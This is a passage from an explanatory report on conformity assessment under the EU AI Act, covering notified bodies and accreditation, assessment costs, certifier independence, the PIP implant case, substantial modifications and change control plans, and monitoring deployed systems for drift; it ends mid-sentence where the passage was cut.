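Accreditation is only a step towards becoming a notified body. The certifier then applies to the notifying authority in its country, which informs the Commission and the other EU states. They have two weeks to object if the certifier is accredited, or two months if it has proved its competence another way. The EU lists notified bodies in a database called NANDO, which RvA's *ASR006 Accreditatie voor aanmelding voor Europese richtlijnen en verordeningen* (2025) refers to.

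Recent announcements make it easy to confuse the two. On 10 March 2026 the German testing company DEKRA (2026) announced that it was the first accredited certification body for biometric systems under the AI Act. RvA had accredited it for remote biometric systems, emotion recognition and biometric categorisation (sorting people by physical or behavioural traits). Two weeks later BSI (2026) announced RvA accreditation for the same three types.

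DEKRA's statement confirms the reported accreditation, but the company does not claim to be a notified body under the AI Act. Its online list of Dutch accreditations includes one for product certification under ISO/IEC 17065, number C001. The list does not mention biometric systems, so a customer should check the scope document for C001.

BSI calls its accreditation "temporary", which fits a procedure set out in RvA's *BR001-UK* (2025). The procedure is for certifiers that need accreditation to be designated but may not do the work until they are designated, so RvA cannot watch them do it. RvA checks everything except the work itself and grants an accreditation for one year. After designation, RvA attends the first assessment and reviews the file. If RvA cannot finish this within a year of the designation, the accreditation lapses.

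BSI does not say which procedure RvA used, but this one seems the most likely. DEKRA faces the same circular problem, so its accreditation may be temporary too. If so, RvA has not yet seen either company assess a biometric system under the AI Act. This is not a criticism of either company, since every certifier needs a first customer, but a provider should know it before paying to be that customer.

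BSI's *EU AI Act Conformity Assessments* advertises "accredited CE certification" for biometric systems. Providers could easily take this to mean that BSI can already carry out the Annex VII procedure, which only a notified body can do.

As of late 2026, probably no EU state has designated a notified body under the AI Act. Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, estimated in May 2026 that designation procedures might begin only in early 2027, because the EU and the member states first have to adopt implementing rules. Medtech Insight's *Notified Bodies Warn Of Hurdles In The Way Of Their AI Designations* adds that some states are late in appointing the authorities that designate these bodies. The absence of designations is an inference from this timetable, and a state may have moved faster. Providers can look up a certifier in NANDO to check whether it has been designated.

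The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, makes an exception for products such as lifts and medical devices. Bodies already notified under the laws governing those products may assess the AI in them for 18 months from 27 July 2026, if they meet certain conditions. This does not help the provider of the stadium's system.

### Will there be enough notified bodies in time?

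The dates fit together badly:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The temporary power for existing notified bodies begins |
| Early 2027 | Designation under the AI Act might begin, by Team-NB's estimate |
| March 2027 | BSI's accreditation expires, if it is the one-year kind |
| 2 December 2027 | The high-risk rules start to apply to face recognition |
| 27 January 2028 | The temporary power ends |
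| 2 August 2028 | The high-risk rules start to apply to AI in medical devices, lifts and toys |

The temporary power ends six months before the rules for products apply. A manufacturer can use it to have a device assessed early, but the notified body will need to be designated under the AI Act by the time most manufacturers want an assessment.

Accreditation also takes time. In 2025 RvA needed 11 months on average to accredit a new customer and six months to extend an existing accreditation to a new activity, according to its *Optimization of our services*. RvA attributes the slower extensions to staff leaving. Certifiers that announced their applications in advance waited 87 days, but only 12 had done so. A certifier that applies for an extension in early 2027 and waits six months would have only a few months to get designated and assess its first face recognition system before December.

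Notified bodies for medical devices don't depend on accreditation in this way, because authorities check their competence by other means. Even so, Team-NB warns that its members may have to go through designation again for the AI Act. It expects bottlenecks near the deadline and fears that the Act will fail for medical devices. Its members would benefit from quick and simple designation, so they have an interest in raising these concerns.

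The early years of the EU's Medical Devices Regulation suggest that the alarm is justified. The regulation entered into force in May 2017, but the first notified body was not designated until January 2019. The rules began to apply in May 2021, a year later than planned because of the pandemic. By October 2022, according to the Commission, notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates. In March 2023 the EU extended the deadline for many older devices to the end of 2027 or 2028. Many manufacturers also contributed to the delays by applying late or sending incomplete files.

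The AI Act should require fewer third-party assessments outside medicine, because most providers of systems in the listed areas assess themselves. But AI-based medical devices need assessors who understand both medicine and machine learning, and there are few of them. The Digital Omnibus helps a little by letting a body designated under several product laws apply only once for the AI Act, though it doesn't increase the number of assessors.

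A provider that will need a notified body should contact several candidates now, ask when they expect to be designated, and try to reserve a place. Finishing the documentation early also helps, whichever body reviews it.

### What an assessment costs

In its 2021 impact assessment for the AI Act, the Commission assumed that an average high-risk system costs about €170,000. It estimated that meeting the requirements would add €6,000 to €7,000, and verification another €3,000 to €7,500. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes a much higher estimate to the Commission, of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain high-risk systems. This second-hand figure covers the whole additional cost of compliance, not just the price of a certificate.

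The Commission's figure for verification looks too low for a thorough outside assessment. Assuming an assessor charges €1,500 a day, €7,500 pays for five days, or about 40 hours. In Singapore's pilot, testing a single application often took longer than that, and the testers did not audit the provider's quality management or read its full technical documentation.

A company's biggest expense may be the quality management system it sets up before the certifier arrives. A study for the Commission put the cost of building one from scratch at €193,000 to €330,000, plus about €71,000 a year to maintain it. A medical device maker already has most of this system, but a start-up with one product may have none of it. The start-up should get a quote that lists the audit, the tests, later surveillance and any repeat tests separately, since a cheap first assessment can become expensive if every correction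 costs extra.

### Certifiers that also give advice

Certifiers already have a reason to please the providers who pay them, and they have a stronger one if they also sell those providers advice. A firm that helped a provider fix its ranking program will find it awkward to conclude that the fix did not work.

The accreditation standards deal with this mostly by keeping the two jobs apart. Under 17065, a certifier may not advise its clients on the products it certifies or suggest that certification would be easier or cheaper with a particular consultant. Article 31 of the AI Act bars notified bodies from any activity that could compromise their independence, particularly consultancy.

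The line between certifying and advising can be hard to draw. A certifier may tell a vendor that its program shortlists too few women, but if it recommends different training data, it is giving advice. Many certifiers also belong to groups that sell consulting. ISO/IEC 17065 allows a sister company to advise the same client as long as the people who manage the certifier and make its decisions stay out of that work. This rule offers some protection, but the same owner still profits from both companies.

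BSI, for example, offers to test algorithms and datasets alongside its conformity assessments. Testing is a normal part of certification. It becomes a problem only if the testers help the provider improve the system and their colleagues then certify it. A provider that wants help should hire one firm for advice and an unrelated one for the certificate, even though the second firm has to learn about the system from the beginning.

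Accreditors have a milder form of the same problem, because they call the certifiers they supervise "customers". In RvA's latest customer surveys, a quarter of respondents felt that it did not adequately represent their interests, and RvA wondered whether its roles as regulator and service provider are compatible. Some dissatisfaction is probably healthy, and it would be more worrying if every certifier were happy with its accreditor.

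### The PIP breast implants

The best-known failure of a notified body involved the French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), which sold breast implants to hundreds of thousands of women around the world. For years, PIP filled many of the implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. French authorities discovered this in 2010 and took the implants off the market.

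The implants carried the CE mark, and TÜV Rheinland was the notified body that had assessed PIP's quality system. Its auditors visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008, and announced every visit in advance. They never examined the business records or ordered tests of the implants. PIP's founder later told police he had instructed his staff to hide the unapproved gel from TÜV. A French court sent him to prison for fraud.

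Elisabeth Schmitt, a German woman who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that delivery notes and invoices would have shown that PIP was not using the approved gel. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU's Court of Justice what a notified body has to do. In February 2017 the EU court answered that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records, but had to act if there was evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. National law would determine whether patients could claim damages.

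The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim four months later because TÜV Rheinland had had no reason for suspicion. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, the same court said that notified bodies can in principle be liable to patients, and sent the case back to a lower court. A French appeal court cleared TÜV Rheinland in 2015, but the country's highest civil court overturned that ruling in 2018. In 2021 the Paris Court of Appeal found the company negligent and liable to some of the women.

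TÜV Rheinland argued in its defence that PIP had deceived it too, which is true, and no audit can catch every determined fraudster. But under the EU court's ruling, a certifier has no duty to look further unless it has evidence of a problem, and a certifier that checks less is less likely to find any. The French outcome is more convincing, because patients rely on a notified body precisely when the manufacturer is dishonest.

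### Would today's safeguards be enough?

After the scandal, the EU tightened its rules for medical devices. Notified bodies now have to make an unannounced visit to each manufacturer at least once every five years and test samples of the devices. Annex VII of the AI Act doesn't require unannounced audits, or new tests during periodic audits.

This gap is strange because deceiving an auditor is easier with software than with silicone, which has to be physically hidden. A provider can show the auditor a tuned version of its face recognition system and install a different one at the stadium. But checking software is also cheaper, because the certifier can test the live system without warning and compare its results with those of the certified version. Providers and certifiers could write such tests into their contracts without waiting for the law to change.

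Accreditors provide another safeguard by checking the certifiers themselves. RvA assesses each certifier in a four-year cycle of three surveillance assessments and a full reassessment, and examines a sample of its work each time. It can suspend a certifier that misleads its assessors or is no longer impartial. A suspended certifier may not issue new certificates but must keep supervising the existing ones.

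These checks are good at finding certifiers that lack competence or break the rules on consulting. They are less likely to catch a certifier that follows its procedures without asking difficult questions, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors apparently did. They are also hard for the public to use. A football fan whom the stadium's system mistakes for a banned hooligan cannot complain to RvA about the provider, and can normally report the certifier only after going through the certifier's own complaints procedure.

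Liability would give certifiers a stronger reason to look closely. The AI Act requires notified bodies to have liability insurance, but it does not say when the fan could claim damages from one. That may depend on the country, as the PIP rulings show.

Another option is for a public authority to choose the certifier and collect the fee, so that providers cannot shop around for a lenient one. This would address the conflict of interest more directly than any rule on consulting. But it requires several qualified bodies, and there may not be enough under the AI Act for years. In the meantime, the shortage offers some protection, since a certifier with a long waiting list can easily replace a client it loses.

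### Before signing a contract

A provider can check most of what matters in an afternoon:

- **The scope of the accreditation.** The accreditor publishes a document that lists the activities covered. If the accreditation is temporary, RvA requires this document to state it clearly.
- **The entry in NANDO.** If the law requires a notified body, the entry must cover the AI Act and the type of system. An entry for medical devices does not cover face recognition.
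- **The people doing the work.** The provider should ask for the assessors' experience with similar systems and for the names of any subcontractors. RvA does not accredit a certifier for work that it always hands over completely to others.
- **Other business with the same group.** The certifier should disclose any advice that it or a sister company has given the provider.
- **The wording of a voluntary certificate.** For a voluntary check against legal requirements, RvA only accredits certifiers whose statements express justified trust that the law has been followed. A certifier that promises the vendor of a ranking program a certificate of compliance with the AI Act is promising too much.
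- **What happens if the certifier loses its accreditation.** If RvA withdraws it against the certifier's will, certificates with more than six months left to run have to be withdrawn within six months. The contract should settle who then pays for a new assessment.

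## Deciding when a changed system needs a new assessment

A certificate covers one version of an AI system, used for one purpose. Most providers soon change the system by retraining it on newer data, rewording the instructions to its language model or connecting it to new tools, and their suppliers also replace models. After each change, someone has to decide whether the old test results still apply. Requiring a new assessment every time would lead providers to put off improvements, as some makers of conventional software already do. But if reassessment were never required, a provider could get a careful first version certified and sell something quite different a year later.

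### Changes the provider may not notice

CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper from a Brussels think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft, distinguishes changes to the model, the software around it, the safeguards, and the way people oversee the system. For a program that ranks job applicants, they could look like this:

| Change | Who makes it | Does the vendor notice? |
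|---|---|---|
| Retraining on the past year's applications | Vendor | Yes, but it will only see that older applicants do worse if it tests for that |
| New instructions to the language model | Vendor | Yes, though developers may think the change too small to record |
| A new tool, such as a web search on each applicant | Vendor | Yes |
| Different scoring weights or a lower cut-off for the shortlist | Employer, in the settings | Only if the program sends the settings back |
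| Recruiters stop reading the CVs at the bottom of the list | Employer | Hardly ever |
| A new version of the language model | Supplier | Only if the supplier announces it or the vendor keeps testing |
| Different applicants, for example after a nearby factory closes | Nobody | Only through monitoring |

A change to one system can also harm another that nobody has changed. CERRE describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another monitors them on the ward afterwards. The ward system raises the alarm later for patients whom the first system rates as low-risk. The first system's provider then recalibrates it on data from newer patients, which makes it more accurate for elderly people. But the other vendor validated the ward system with the old risk estimates, so its alarms may now come too late for some patients, even if both providers followed their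 own procedures.

### What the AI Act counts as a substantial modification

Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment when a high-risk system is substantially modified, even if the system stays with its current user. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change to a system already on the market that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the purpose for which it was assessed.

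Changes that the provider planned for are therefore exempt from a new assessment. Article 43(4) makes this explicit for systems that continue to learn in use. The provider must have determined the changes in advance and described them in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment.

In one of CERRE's examples, a retailer buys a program assessed for ranking outside applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer's HR department then starts using it to pick employees for promotion, feeds it performance reviews and attendance records, and adds a feature that analyses videos of candidates. Unless the first assessment anticipated all these changes, they are very likely a substantial modification. Because the retailer made them, it becomes the provider of the modified system and has to carry out the new assessment.

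Smaller changes are harder to classify. The retailer might use the program for all its vacancies, retrain it every year or lower the cut-off for the shortlist, or the vendor might switch to a newer language model. CERRE gives no firm answer for any of these, because a lot depends on what the first assessment covered.

That gives the provider a reason to define the first assessment broadly. If the vendor assessed its program for all office jobs, it can later offer the program for accountants without a new assessment, but not if it assessed the program only for receptionists. With a broad definition, the vendor has to test the program on the whole range of jobs, and an assessor should check that it did.

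The Commission's "Blue Guide" to EU product rules, as summarised by CERRE, says that when a modified product needs a new assessment, manufacturers don't have to repeat tests on aspects the modification did not affect. If the vendor only changes how the program reads scanned CVs, it may be able to reuse its cybersecurity evidence.

The weakest point is that some providers can decide for themselves whether a change requires a new assessment. Hiring software goes through internal control, so the provider judges whether its own change is substantial and, if it is, repeats the assessment itself. For a face recognition system assessed under Annex VII, the provider must tell the notified body about any change that could affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the system needs a new assessment or just a supplement to its certificate. Having the notified body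 decide is clearly better, because a provider saves money by calling a change minor.

Vendors of programs that reach the market before 2 December 2027 have even more to gain, because a significant design change would end those programs' exemption from the high-risk rules. A recital in the Act treats such a change as essentially the same as a substantial modification.

### When a MISSION KI result lapses

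The voluntary German standard for low-risk AI is stricter. A result covers only the version assessed and, according to the OECD's catalogue entry, lapses after a change of purpose, a significant modification or a material change in outside conditions.

The two rules differ most when outside conditions change. The AI Act requires a new conformity assessment only if the system itself changes. A program that ranks applicants therefore doesn't need one if it gets worse because the applicants have changed, although the provider must still monitor it and correct faults. A MISSION KI result would lapse in the same situation. The MISSION KI rule is better for buyers, because they care whether the result is still true, regardless of what changed.

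The entry mentions no exemption for planned changes either. Small corrections presumably leave a result valid. Under a strict reading, even correcting a spelling mistake would create a new version without a valid result, which would make the condition about *significant* modifications pointless. The company behind the mail-order shop's service assistant can therefore keep its result if it changes the colour of the chat window, but not if it changes the language model.

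Between these extremes, the company has to decide for itself whether a new assessment is needed, and no outside body withdraws a result that has lapsed. The shop should therefore ask which version the report covers and check whether its customers are using the same one.

### EN 18286 requires a review, not a verdict

The October 2025 draft of EN 18286, the quality management standard, adopts the Act's definition of substantial modification almost word for word. It explains how the provider should deal with changes but does not specify how large a change has to be to count as substantial.

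The CEN-CENELEC draft requires the provider to control planned changes and review the consequences of unintended ones. The provider must act where needed if a change makes the system worse, reveals a gap in monitoring or creates a risk that the provider had not documented and accepted at the previous assessment. The technical documentation must cover all versions, including planned changes.

The duty to look for unintended changes is valuable because it covers much of what a vendor would otherwise miss. For example, a vendor that never checks whether its supplier has replaced the language model lacks the procedures the draft requires.

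The draft has looser rules for planned changes. It lists useful details that the documentation "can include", such as the expected effect on performance, a step-by-step procedure with numerical limits for the test results, and the combined impact of all the changes, but it requires none of them. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the AI Act doesn't specify the level of detail either. A vendor could write that it will "update the language model as needed" and argue that it has planned for every future model. An assessor should reject such a plan, but no clause specifies how much more detail it needs.

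### How a change plan works

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, has the most developed answer. It proposed "predetermined change control plans" in 2019, and Congress wrote them into law in December 2022. FDA first completed its guidance on these plans in December 2024, and the current version is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

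A manufacturer submits the plan with the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can later make the changes in the plan without asking again. The plan is meant for changes that would normally require a new submission, whether people make them or the software makes them automatically as it learns. For smaller changes, the manufacturer usually just keeps records.

The plan has three parts. The right-hand column gives an example of each for a hypothetical program that flags possible melanomas in photographs of moles.

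| Part | What it describes | Mole program |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The specific changes the manufacturer intends to make | Retraining up to twice a year on photographs from the same types of camera |
| Modification protocol | How the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce each change | The new version must mark at least 90 per cent of melanomas and clear at least 80 per cent of harmless moles, in patients whose photographs it was not trained on. It may not get worse for any skin tone. Otherwise the old version stays in use |
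| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer reduces the risks | If most new photographs show light skin, the program could get worse on dark skin, so each retraining needs a minimum number of photographs of dark skin |

The protocol does most of the work, because it fixes the pass mark before anyone has seen the new version's results.

The makers of Fibresolve, a program that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, have used such a plan for a real update. According to *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, the new version had to meet the same overall targets as the original for recognising patients with the disease and ruling it out in others. No patient could appear in both the training and the test data. The developers also had to show that the update was not inferior to the previous version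 for subgroups of patients.

*Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) lists changes that a plan can cover: new inputs (such as images from another type of device), a retrained or redesigned model, and slight adaptations of the intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that a plan does not give the manufacturer blanket permission for new uses or for replacing the model at will.

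Change plans also only help with changes that the manufacturer can foresee. In *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation and its implications*, Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026) welcome a Commission proposal to add such plans to the EU's medical device law, but they argue that developers of innovative AI often cannot anticipate the changes they will want. They add that in the US, how much freedom a plan gives depends on what the regulator will accept. One of them works for the device maker Philips, which would benefit from more freedom, but the point about foresight is hard to dispute.

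The FDA's caution also makes a manufacturer's plan for changes trustworthy, because the agency reads the plan before the device goes on sale. The AI Act has a similar exemption for planned changes, but the vendor of a ranking program writes and approves its own plan and checks for itself whether it has followed it.

### Few devices have a plan

*Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026) covers AI-enabled devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4 per cent) had an authorised change control plan, according to *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026).

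Other counts are higher. Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, found plans for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024 (16.7 per cent). *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices*, a review of records up to April 2026, found 22 radiology devices with plans from 2025 alone. That makes 50 devices in two years, seven more than Dabek and colleagues found in three.

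The public records are probably part of the reason. For nine of the 34 radiology devices with plans, the FDA's database did not match the device's own summary, and the reviewers had to determine by hand whether the device had a plan. If researchers who study these plans can't easily tell which devices have one, hospitals will struggle too.

In every count, most devices have no plan. Dabek and colleagues call this a possible missed opportunity to improve devices and suspect unidentified barriers. Plans may also be rare because the guidance is recent. Almost two thirds of the radiology devices with plans received clearance in 2025, so use may be growing. Manufacturers also generally lock their models after authorisation, according to *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI that adapts over time, and a manufacturer that does not intend to change its model has little use for a plan. The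 studies count plans and describe their contents, so they can't show whether devices with plans get better or safer.

Eglovitch also reports what the public descriptions of the 43 plans contain:

- 90 per cent list the modifications.
- 83 per cent describe a protocol for making and testing them.
- 74 per cent explain how the manufacturer will notify users.
- 72 per cent mention an impact assessment.

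More than a quarter therefore lack public documentation of at least one of these elements. The radiology review scored the devices' documentation from 0 to 8, and the average was 5. Most of the planned changes were retraining, support for more equipment and improvements to the algorithm. None of the public summaries described continuous monitoring or specified what drop in performance would trigger retraining.

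The FDA may have seen these details in the full plans. But doctors who use a device cannot tell from the public summary how bad its results would have to get before the manufacturer acted.

### One program, three changes

Suppose the company behind the mole program built it on a supplier's image model and had it assessed for use by dermatologists, with the change plan described above. The company now makes three changes. MISSION KI's standard is not meant for a medical device like this and appears here only for comparison.

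The company retrains the program on new photographs. The new version finds 93 per cent of melanomas overall, but on dark skin the figure dropped from 91 to 86 per cent. Under the plan, the company may not release this version. The company collects more photographs and trains again, and the next version finds 94 per cent overall and 92 per cent on dark skin. The company can release this one without a new assessment in the EU or a new submission in the US. Without a plan, the company would have to argue about whether the retraining had "affected" compliance.

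Next, the company offers the same version to family doctors, who see a much higher proportion of harmless moles. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 moles that dermatologists photograph are melanomas. If the program finds 94 of them and wrongly marks 20 per cent of the harmless moles, it marks 274 moles in total, and about one in three of those is a melanoma. If only 10 of every 1,000 moles that family doctors photograph are melanomas, the program marks about 207, and only one in 22 of those is a melanoma. Family doctors will either send many healthy patients to a specialist or learn to ignore the program.

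This changes the intended purpose under the AI Act if the company wrote "for dermatologists" in its instructions. If it wrote "for doctors", the intended purpose stays the same, but the first assessment should have included family doctors.

Finally, the company replaces the image model with one from another supplier. This may take a developer an afternoon, but it can invalidate every figure in the test report. Even if the program still finds 94 per cent of melanomas, it may miss different ones, including types that the old version always caught.

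| Rule | Retraining within the plan | Offering it to family doctors | Replacing the image model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act | No new assessment | New assessment if the instructions named dermatologists | Probably a new assessment, unless the plan covered the switch |
| EN 18286 (draft) | Follow the plan and update the documentation | Review the risks and treat a change of purpose as substantial | Evaluate the supplier, verify the model and review the risks |
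| MISSION KI | Result survives only if the retraining is not a significant modification | Result lapses | Result almost certainly lapses |
| FDA | No new submission | Probably a new submission | Probably a new submission |

The rules mostly agree about the new users and the new image model. They differ most on retraining, which is likely to be the change a provider makes most often. The FDA's approach handles retraining best, because the plan stopped the version that was worse for people with dark skin and let the better one through without delay. Requiring a new assessment for both versions would have delayed the improvement, and exempting all retraining would have let the worse version through.

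### How large a change is too large?

The EU AI Act's *Article 96* obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification. In June 2026, CERRE still described them as forthcoming.

Under the Commission's threshold for general-purpose AI models, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes the provider of the new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing power used to train the original, according to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 27*. This threshold is easy to check but would make little sense for a program that ranks job applicants. An employer can change the cut-off for the shortlist with almost no computing power, and thousands of applicants may get a different result.

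A threshold based on results would work better. CERRE suggests performance thresholds where they are feasible, along with lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial. EU guidance on medical device software already gives examples of both kinds of change. For a ranking program, the guidelines could treat any change as substantial if it lowers accuracy for one group by more than a set number of percentage points.

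But thresholds only catch harm that the test measures. If the vendor adds the analysis of applicants' videos, accuracy may stay the same while people with a speech impairment get lower scores, and nobody will notice unless the test includes such people. New functions therefore need a separate rule that applies regardless of the test results.

CERRE wants to exempt routine updates from the regime because providers might otherwise avoid improving their systems. Its corporate members would save money under this rule, but the argument is sound for updates that pass a test set in advance. It is much weaker for updates that are "routine" only because they happen often.

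Many providers test a new version by sending some users to it and comparing the results with the old version's. CERRE finds it unclear whether this counts as development or as releasing a modified system. The answer should be fairly simple for job applicants, who need the same protection as everyone else if a rejection by the test version means they lose a real job.

### When a supplier replaces the model

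The vendor of the ranking program is responsible to the authorities for the whole system, including the language model it buys. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires a written agreement in which the supplier commits to provide the information, technical access and other help the vendor needs to comply. However, CERRE notes that the Act contains little detail on how companies along the supply chain should tell each other about modifications.

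The law also fits poorly when a supplier changes the model without telling the vendor. A third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Taken literally, this could make the supplier responsible for a ranking program it has never heard of. This is very unlikely to be the intention, since one model may be used in thousands of products. Holding the vendor responsible is more reasonable, because it chose to build on a model that someone else can change, but it can only meet this responsibility if it learns of the change.

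The draft of EN 18286 requires vendors to monitor their suppliers and verify what they deliver. It should also have required vendors to tell suppliers what is expected of them, and to link each version of a system to the exact version of the model inside it, but it only recommends these steps. Without that link, an assessor can't tell whether the tested system and the one on sale use the same model.

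A vendor can solve much of the problem with a contract that guarantees a fixed model version, several months' notice before the supplier switches that version off, and access to the new one for testing. It can also run the same few hundred test applications through the program every night and compare the rankings, which may reveal an unannounced change by the next morning. A small vendor may have trouble getting a large supplier to accept these contract terms, but it can run the nightly test without the supplier's agreement.

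### Small changes that add up

Suppose the mole program's plan allowed each new version to be up to two percentage points worse than the one before. After six updates, the share of melanomas it finds on dark skin could fall from 92 to 80 per cent, even though every update passed.

Fibresolve's rules prevent this for the overall results, because every new version has to meet the original targets. For subgroups, the developers compare the new version only with the previous one. If the plan lets a version do slightly worse and still count as "not inferior", and has no other safeguard, a subgroup's results could get slightly worse with each update.

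The draft of EN 18286 mentions the cumulative impact of planned changes, but only as one of the things a provider can document. CERRE suggests that the Commission consider a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, and warns that this would create extra work for providers.

The extra work seems modest if the check consists mainly of tests. The provider can compare each new version with both its predecessor and the version originally assessed, which also makes a decline easier to detect. With 500 melanomas in the test, a result of 92 per cent has a margin of error of about 2.4 points, so a two-point drop between versions can easily be due to chance, while a twelve-point drop from the original is too large for that. The provider should keep the original version working and add new test cases each time, because developers who keep testing on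 the same photographs will gradually fit the program to them.

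## Monitoring a system between assessments

A system can stop meeting the conditions of its certificate even if nobody changes it after the assessment, because a test result only holds for cases like the ones in the test. If a program that ranks job applicants passed with 95 per cent accuracy in spring, somebody has to check whether it is still that accurate in autumn.

### How an unchanged system gets worse

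A system can behave differently when its inputs change, as one did during the Covid-19 pandemic. Many US hospitals use a program from the software company Epic that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that daily alerts rose by 43 per cent around the time the virus arrived, although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, so alerts per patient more than doubled. The University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

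The count does not show how many alerts were false. Hospitals had postponed routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker, and some of the extra alerts were probably justified. But a nurse who gets twice as many alerts per patient has less time for each one, even if the program is as accurate as before.

Users also adapt. Applicants find out which phrases lead to a high rank and copy them into their CVs. Recruiters who checked every ranking in the first month may check none by the sixth.

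In a feedback loop, a system influences the data that people later use to train or judge it. If a ranking program favours men and the vendor retrains it on the resulting hires, the next version's training data will include even fewer successful women. Jacobs and colleagues warn that such loops can make a system more and more biased, and that assessment procedures designed for physical production may not detect this. A loop can also make monitoring unreliable. Recruiters mostly hire from the top of the list, so if the vendor counts every hire as a correct ranking, the program will look accurate even if it ranks candidates badly.

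In *Trustworthy AI Operations*, a paper from Fraunhofer IAIS, Fink, Helmer and colleagues (2026) distinguish data drift (a change in the inputs) from concept drift (a change in how inputs relate to the right outputs). The mail-order shop's service assistant could suffer from concept drift if the shop shortens its return period from 30 days to 14 and nobody updates the database. Customers will ask the same questions as before, so a check that only looks at the inputs can't detect that the old answer is now wrong.

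### What to record

ETSI's *Continuous Auditing Based Conformity Assessment for AI-enabled systems* (2026), a specification from a European standards body for telecommunications and digital technology, lists the evidence to keep from a system in use. It includes inputs and outputs, error rates, settings, incident reports and the parameters of the model that is actually running. For the ranking program, the records could look like this:

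| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Versions of the program and its language model, and the employer's settings | Whether someone did change something after all |
| Main features of each application, such as language, job and years of experience | New kinds of applicants |
| Applications the program could not read | A new file format, or a fault |
| Scores, and the share of each group that makes the shortlist | A ranking that increasingly favours one group |
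| How often recruiters overrule the ranking | Falling trust, or blind trust |
| Interviews, hires and how the new employees did | Whether the rankings were right |
| Complaints | Failures that none of the figures capture |

The AI Act requires companies to keep a high-risk system's automatic logs for at least six months. That is too short if an employer only finds out after a six-month probation period whether it hired the right person. An example in the ETSI specification keeps measurement data for 180 days, so an auditor who came once a year would find about half of the year's data gone. Data protection law is a reason to delete CVs early, but the vendor can often still keep the score and a few general features.

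### Spotting a shift in the inputs

Software can compare this month's inputs with the training data every night, because the comparison doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Fink and colleagues suggest the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test for numbers, such as years of experience, and the chi-square test for categories, such as job type. Both tests show whether a difference is larger than chance would explain.

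With enough data, almost every difference is statistically significant. If the vendor compares 100,000 old applications with 100,000 new ones, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test detects a gap as small as about 0.6 percentage points between the two cumulative distributions, and a gap that small will rarely matter.

The population stability index measures the size of a shift. The tester divides the cases into groups, subtracts each group's old share from its new share, multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old one, and adds up the results. According to a common rule of thumb that ETSI mentions, a value below 0.1 indicates stability and one above 0.25 indicates a major shift. ETSI's example sets the alarm at 0.20.

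Suppose half of the applicants in the training data were under 30, 40 per cent were between 30 and 50, and 10 per cent were older. Then a nearby factory closes, and the shares become 35, 40 and 25 per cent:

(0.35 − 0.50) × ln(0.35/0.50) + (0.25 − 0.10) × ln(0.25/0.10) ≈ 0.05 + 0.14 = 0.19

The share of older applicants has grown to two and a half times what it was without triggering an alarm. A vendor that knows its program is weakest with older applicants should set a separate, stricter threshold for them. The ETSI specification requires providers to justify each threshold by the system's use and risk, although its own example relies on the rule of thumb.

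A vendor can use an alarm about inputs to decide what to check, but the alarm does not prove that the system has got worse, since the program may rank older applicants just as well as younger ones.

### Finding out whether the answers were right

A company monitoring an AI system often learns late, or never, whether an output was correct. For example, the program from the previous section looks for melanomas in photographs of moles. Doctors remove and examine the moles it marks, so they discover false alarms within days. But a melanoma it misses may turn up years later at another clinic. If the company counts only moles that a laboratory has examined, the program will seem to find every melanoma.

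The company can address this by having specialists check a random sample of the cases the program passed over. At the rates assumed in the previous section, the program would leave 7,260 of 10,000 moles photographed by dermatologists unmarked, and 60 of those would be melanomas. If specialists re-examine one in ten of the unmarked moles, they should find about six melanomas. This is a lot of work for a rough estimate, but without it the company learns almost nothing about how often the program misses a melanoma, which is its most dangerous error.

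The vendor of the ranking program could ask two recruiters to rate a random sample of applications without seeing the scores. This gives an answer within days, but it only measures agreement with recruiters, who may share the program's biases. Employers could also interview a few randomly chosen applicants from the bottom of the list. Interviews cost more, but they can reveal good candidates the program rejected. Complaints can't replace either check, because most rejected applicants don't know why they were rejected.

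### How long it takes to notice a fall in accuracy

Suppose the ranking program passed its assessment with 95 per cent accuracy, and the vendor wants to notice if accuracy falls to 92 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching the fall. The usual approximation for the number of cases with known outcomes is:

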